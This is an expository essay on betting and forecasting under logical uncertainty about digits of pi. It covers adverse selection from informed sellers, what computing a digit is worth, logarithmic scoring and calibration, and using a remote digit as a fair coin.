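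Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a stranger like this knows the digit. Imagine 1,000 such strangers, each with a different digit of pi. The 950 who don't know their digits all make the offer, and 95 of those digits are 7s. Of the 50 who know, 45 have a digit that isn't a 7 and make the offer, while the other five keep quiet. That makes 995 offers, 95 of them with a 7, so the ticket is worth about 9.5 cents and she should still buy it.

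This assumes that everyone who doesn't know the digit is willing to sell for eight cents. Most sensible people wouldn't be, because they would expect to lose two cents. If only one in ten of them would sell, the 950 make 95 offers, and 9.5 of those are for a 7. Adding the 45 offers from informed sellers makes 140, so the ticket is worth 6.8 cents and she should now refuse. The better an offer looks, the more reason she has to suspect that the seller knows the digit.

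Suppose a stranger instead wants to buy a ticket on a 7 from her for 12 cents. A stranger who knows the digit would buy only when it is a 7, which happens less often but costs her 88 cents each time. The table gives the ticket's value in cents for several starting probabilities that the stranger knows the digit.

| Chance that the stranger knows | Stranger sells; all uninformed people would | Stranger sells; one in ten would | Stranger buys; all uninformed people would | Stranger buys; one in ten would |
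|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 | 9.2 | 10.1 | 10.9 |
| 5% | 9.5 | 6.8 | 10.5 | 14.5 |
| 50% | 5.3 | 1.0 | 18.2 | 55.0 |

The starting probability that the stranger knows the digit depends mainly on its position. Anyone with an internet connection could look up a stored decimal digit of pi, so 50 per cent may be too low. For hexadecimal place 10¹⁶, the stranger would need a supercomputer for a day or so, and one in a thousand might be too high.

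The buyer can protect herself by choosing the digit at random. If the seller commits to charging eight cents for a ticket on any digit, the buyer can roll a ten-sided die and name the digit it shows. Her ticket then wins with probability one in ten whatever the digit of pi is, so she expects to gain two cents even if the seller has computed it. This works only if the seller can't withdraw after hearing her choice.

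Nobody can know the digit at the googolth place, so she doesn't need to worry that the seller knows it. But nobody will ever be able to settle the bet either, so a seller could take eight cents for each of a million such tickets and never have to pay out. She therefore shouldn't pay eight cents for the ticket, even though her credence in a 7 should be one in ten.

### Paying for the answer

Bloom and Demski write in *Logical Uncertainty* that a person who is unsure about an uncomputed digit of pi could become certain with a finite amount of computation. She can therefore ask whether knowing the digit is worth the computation.

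In 1967 I. J. Good published a proof that looking at free evidence before making a decision never lowers a person's expected gain, and raises it if the evidence might change the decision. He later used the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that can change through thinking alone. For example, a chess player's probability of winning from a given position changes as she analyses it, although no piece has moved. With dynamic probabilities, the 1967 argument can also be used to value thinking before a decision. Ordinary probabilities can't be used this way for a digit of pi, because the probability that the digit is a 7, say, is already 0 or 1.

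Suppose someone can buy a $100 ticket that pays $1,000 if a particular decimal digit of pi is 7. At a probability of one in ten, her expected gain is zero. If she computes the digit first, she has a one-in-ten chance of finding a 7 and making $900, and otherwise she doesn't buy. Computing is therefore worth up to $90 to her, or 9 per cent of the payout. If she can also sell a ticket for $100, computing is worth another $90, because nine times in ten she can sell one that won't pay out. If she can buy a ticket on any value from 0 to 9, computing is worth $900, because she can always pick the winner.

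Whether it is worth paying to find the digit depends on its position. Computing the billionth decimal of pi takes under 15 seconds on a desktop processor. If renting one costs $1 an hour, the digit costs less than half a cent, which is worth spending if the ticket pays more than about five cents. The trillionth decimal is in a public file of about 200 gigabytes, which takes between four and five hours to download at 100 megabits a second. If the download costs $2, the ticket has to pay at least $22 to justify it.

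Extracting the digit at hexadecimal place 10¹⁶ would take about 16,400 node-hours on Takahashi's supercomputer, costing $16,400 at $1 per node-hour. The fair price of a ticket on a 7 is now a sixteenth of the payout, and knowing the digit is worth 15/256 of the payout, or about 5.9 per cent. Running the program is therefore worthwhile only if the payout is more than about $280,000 and she can finish before the offer expires.

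Even if a machine doing 10¹⁸ operations a second cost only $1 an hour, far less than any real one, spending a googol operations on the googolth digit would cost about 3 × 10⁷⁸ dollars. No ticket that anyone could honour would repay that, so it is sensible to stay at one in ten and not attempt the computation.

Unknown decimals just beyond the 314 trillionth are an intermediate case. A run that computes one of them also produces trillions of others, so many people betting on different digits could share the cost. Extracting a remote hexadecimal digit produces far fewer digits, so fewer people could share the cost.

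Deciding whether to compute a digit of pi takes thought, and so does deciding whether to give it that thought, but this regress does little harm in practice. The running times of the standard methods are known in advance, so it takes only a minute to estimate how long a computation would take, even when it would take a year.

### Keeping score

A forecaster's logarithmic score for a digit is log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability she gave to the digit that turned up. A lower total is better. Someone who gives each decimal digit a probability of one tenth scores log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, on every digit.

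Another forecaster is always 99 per cent sure of one digit and divides the remaining 1 per cent equally among the other nine. His penalty is 0.01 bits when he is right and log₂ 900, or 9.81 bits, when he is wrong. If he is right one time in ten, his penalty averages 8.83 bits a digit. He would have to be right about two thirds of the time to beat the uniform forecast. If he were completely sure and wrong even once, his penalty would be infinite.

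He does just as badly when he bets money. Suppose he starts with $1 and always divides all his money among ten-cent tickets in proportion to his credences. A correct guess multiplies his money by 9.9, and a wrong one divides it by 90. After one correct guess and nine wrong ones, he has about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ dollars. The uniform forecaster, who spreads her money equally over the ten tickets, still has $1.

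The uniform forecaster loses 3.32 bits a digit whatever the digits are, whether she is forecasting pi, an endless row of 7s or the Champernowne number. Her score therefore can't show that she was right to spread her credence equally. It has to be compared with the scores of other forecasters who had the same time and equipment. On the first billion decimals of pi, 3.32 bits a digit is a poor result, because anyone with a desktop computer can lose almost nothing. No method is known to do better on remote digits.

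Scores hardly distinguish between forecasts that are close together. Someone who gives 7 a probability of 0.1004 and divides the rest equally among the other digits would score only about 1.3 bits worse than the uniform forecaster over a million fair digits. Showing that she was wrong to favor 7 slightly would take far more digits.

Another check is calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 10 per cent of the claims she gives a 10 per cent probability turn out to be true, and likewise for every other probability she uses. To check this on new digits of pi, she could choose 10,000 places just beyond the known decimals, give each a 10 per cent probability of being a 7, and wait for somebody to compute them. If the digits behave like throws of a fair ten-sided die, she should find about 1,000 7s, with a standard deviation of 30. A count of 1,200 would be good evidence that something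 was wrong with her forecasts.

The overconfident forecaster fails much sooner. If his 99 per cent were correct, he would miss three digits in a row only once in a million attempts, but he will usually miss his first three.

Good calibration doesn't show that a forecaster knows much. The uniform forecaster would also be well calibrated on the first billion decimals of pi, even though she could have looked up every one. Looking them up would improve her logarithmic score, so it makes sense to use both checks.

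A bettor should also keep a separate record of the bets that other people offer her. Her forecasts for places she chose herself may be perfectly calibrated even though the tickets that strangers sell her win only 5 per cent of the time. If sellers who don't know the digit offer tickets as readily as sellers who know their ticket will lose, a 5 per cent win rate suggests that about half of all potential sellers know the digit.

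A forecaster can test her method only on digits that somebody can compute, so none of these checks will ever include the googolth digit. Extending the results to the other digits raises the familiar problem of inferring how later digits behave from earlier ones.

### Using a digit as a coin

Two people could settle a dispute by the parity of a remote digit of pi, with odd for heads and even for tails. Bloom and Demski note that air currents and muscle movements also determine how a tossed coin will land, yet we can easily imagine it landing the other way, whereas it is hard to imagine a different digit of pi. Despite this difference, a bet on either is fair if neither side can know or influence the result before the bet closes.

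The position therefore has to be chosen neutrally, since a side that proposes it may have already computed the digit. A round number such as 10¹⁸ is better, but a patient cheat could have prepared for that too. The two sides could each write down a secret number, reveal both at the same time, and use the sum as the position. But then they could use the parity of the sum instead of a digit of pi. The digit is useful mainly when they want a result that stays hidden for a while and that anyone can check later.

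Neither side should be able to compute the digit before the bet closes, but somebody must be able to compute it afterwards. These requirements conflict, because a digit that takes longer to compute is also more expensive to check. Scaled in proportion from Takahashi's run, computing a hexadecimal digit near place 10¹⁸ would take at least 130 days on 512 nodes, or more than eight days on his whole machine. Larger machines exist now, so the bet should close within an hour or so of choosing the place. At $1 per node-hour, checking the digit would cost about $1.6 million. A digit near place 10¹⁶ would cost a hundredth as much to check, but Takahashi's whole machine could compute it in about two hours.

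A cheaper choice is a digit a little past the 314 trillionth decimal place. The two sides can agree on the position now and wait for the next record computation to produce the digit at someone else's expense. They have to trust that nobody involved in the bet is already running such a computation, and they can't be sure when the next record will come.

The googolth digit protects both sides from cheating better than any of these, but they could never find out who had won.
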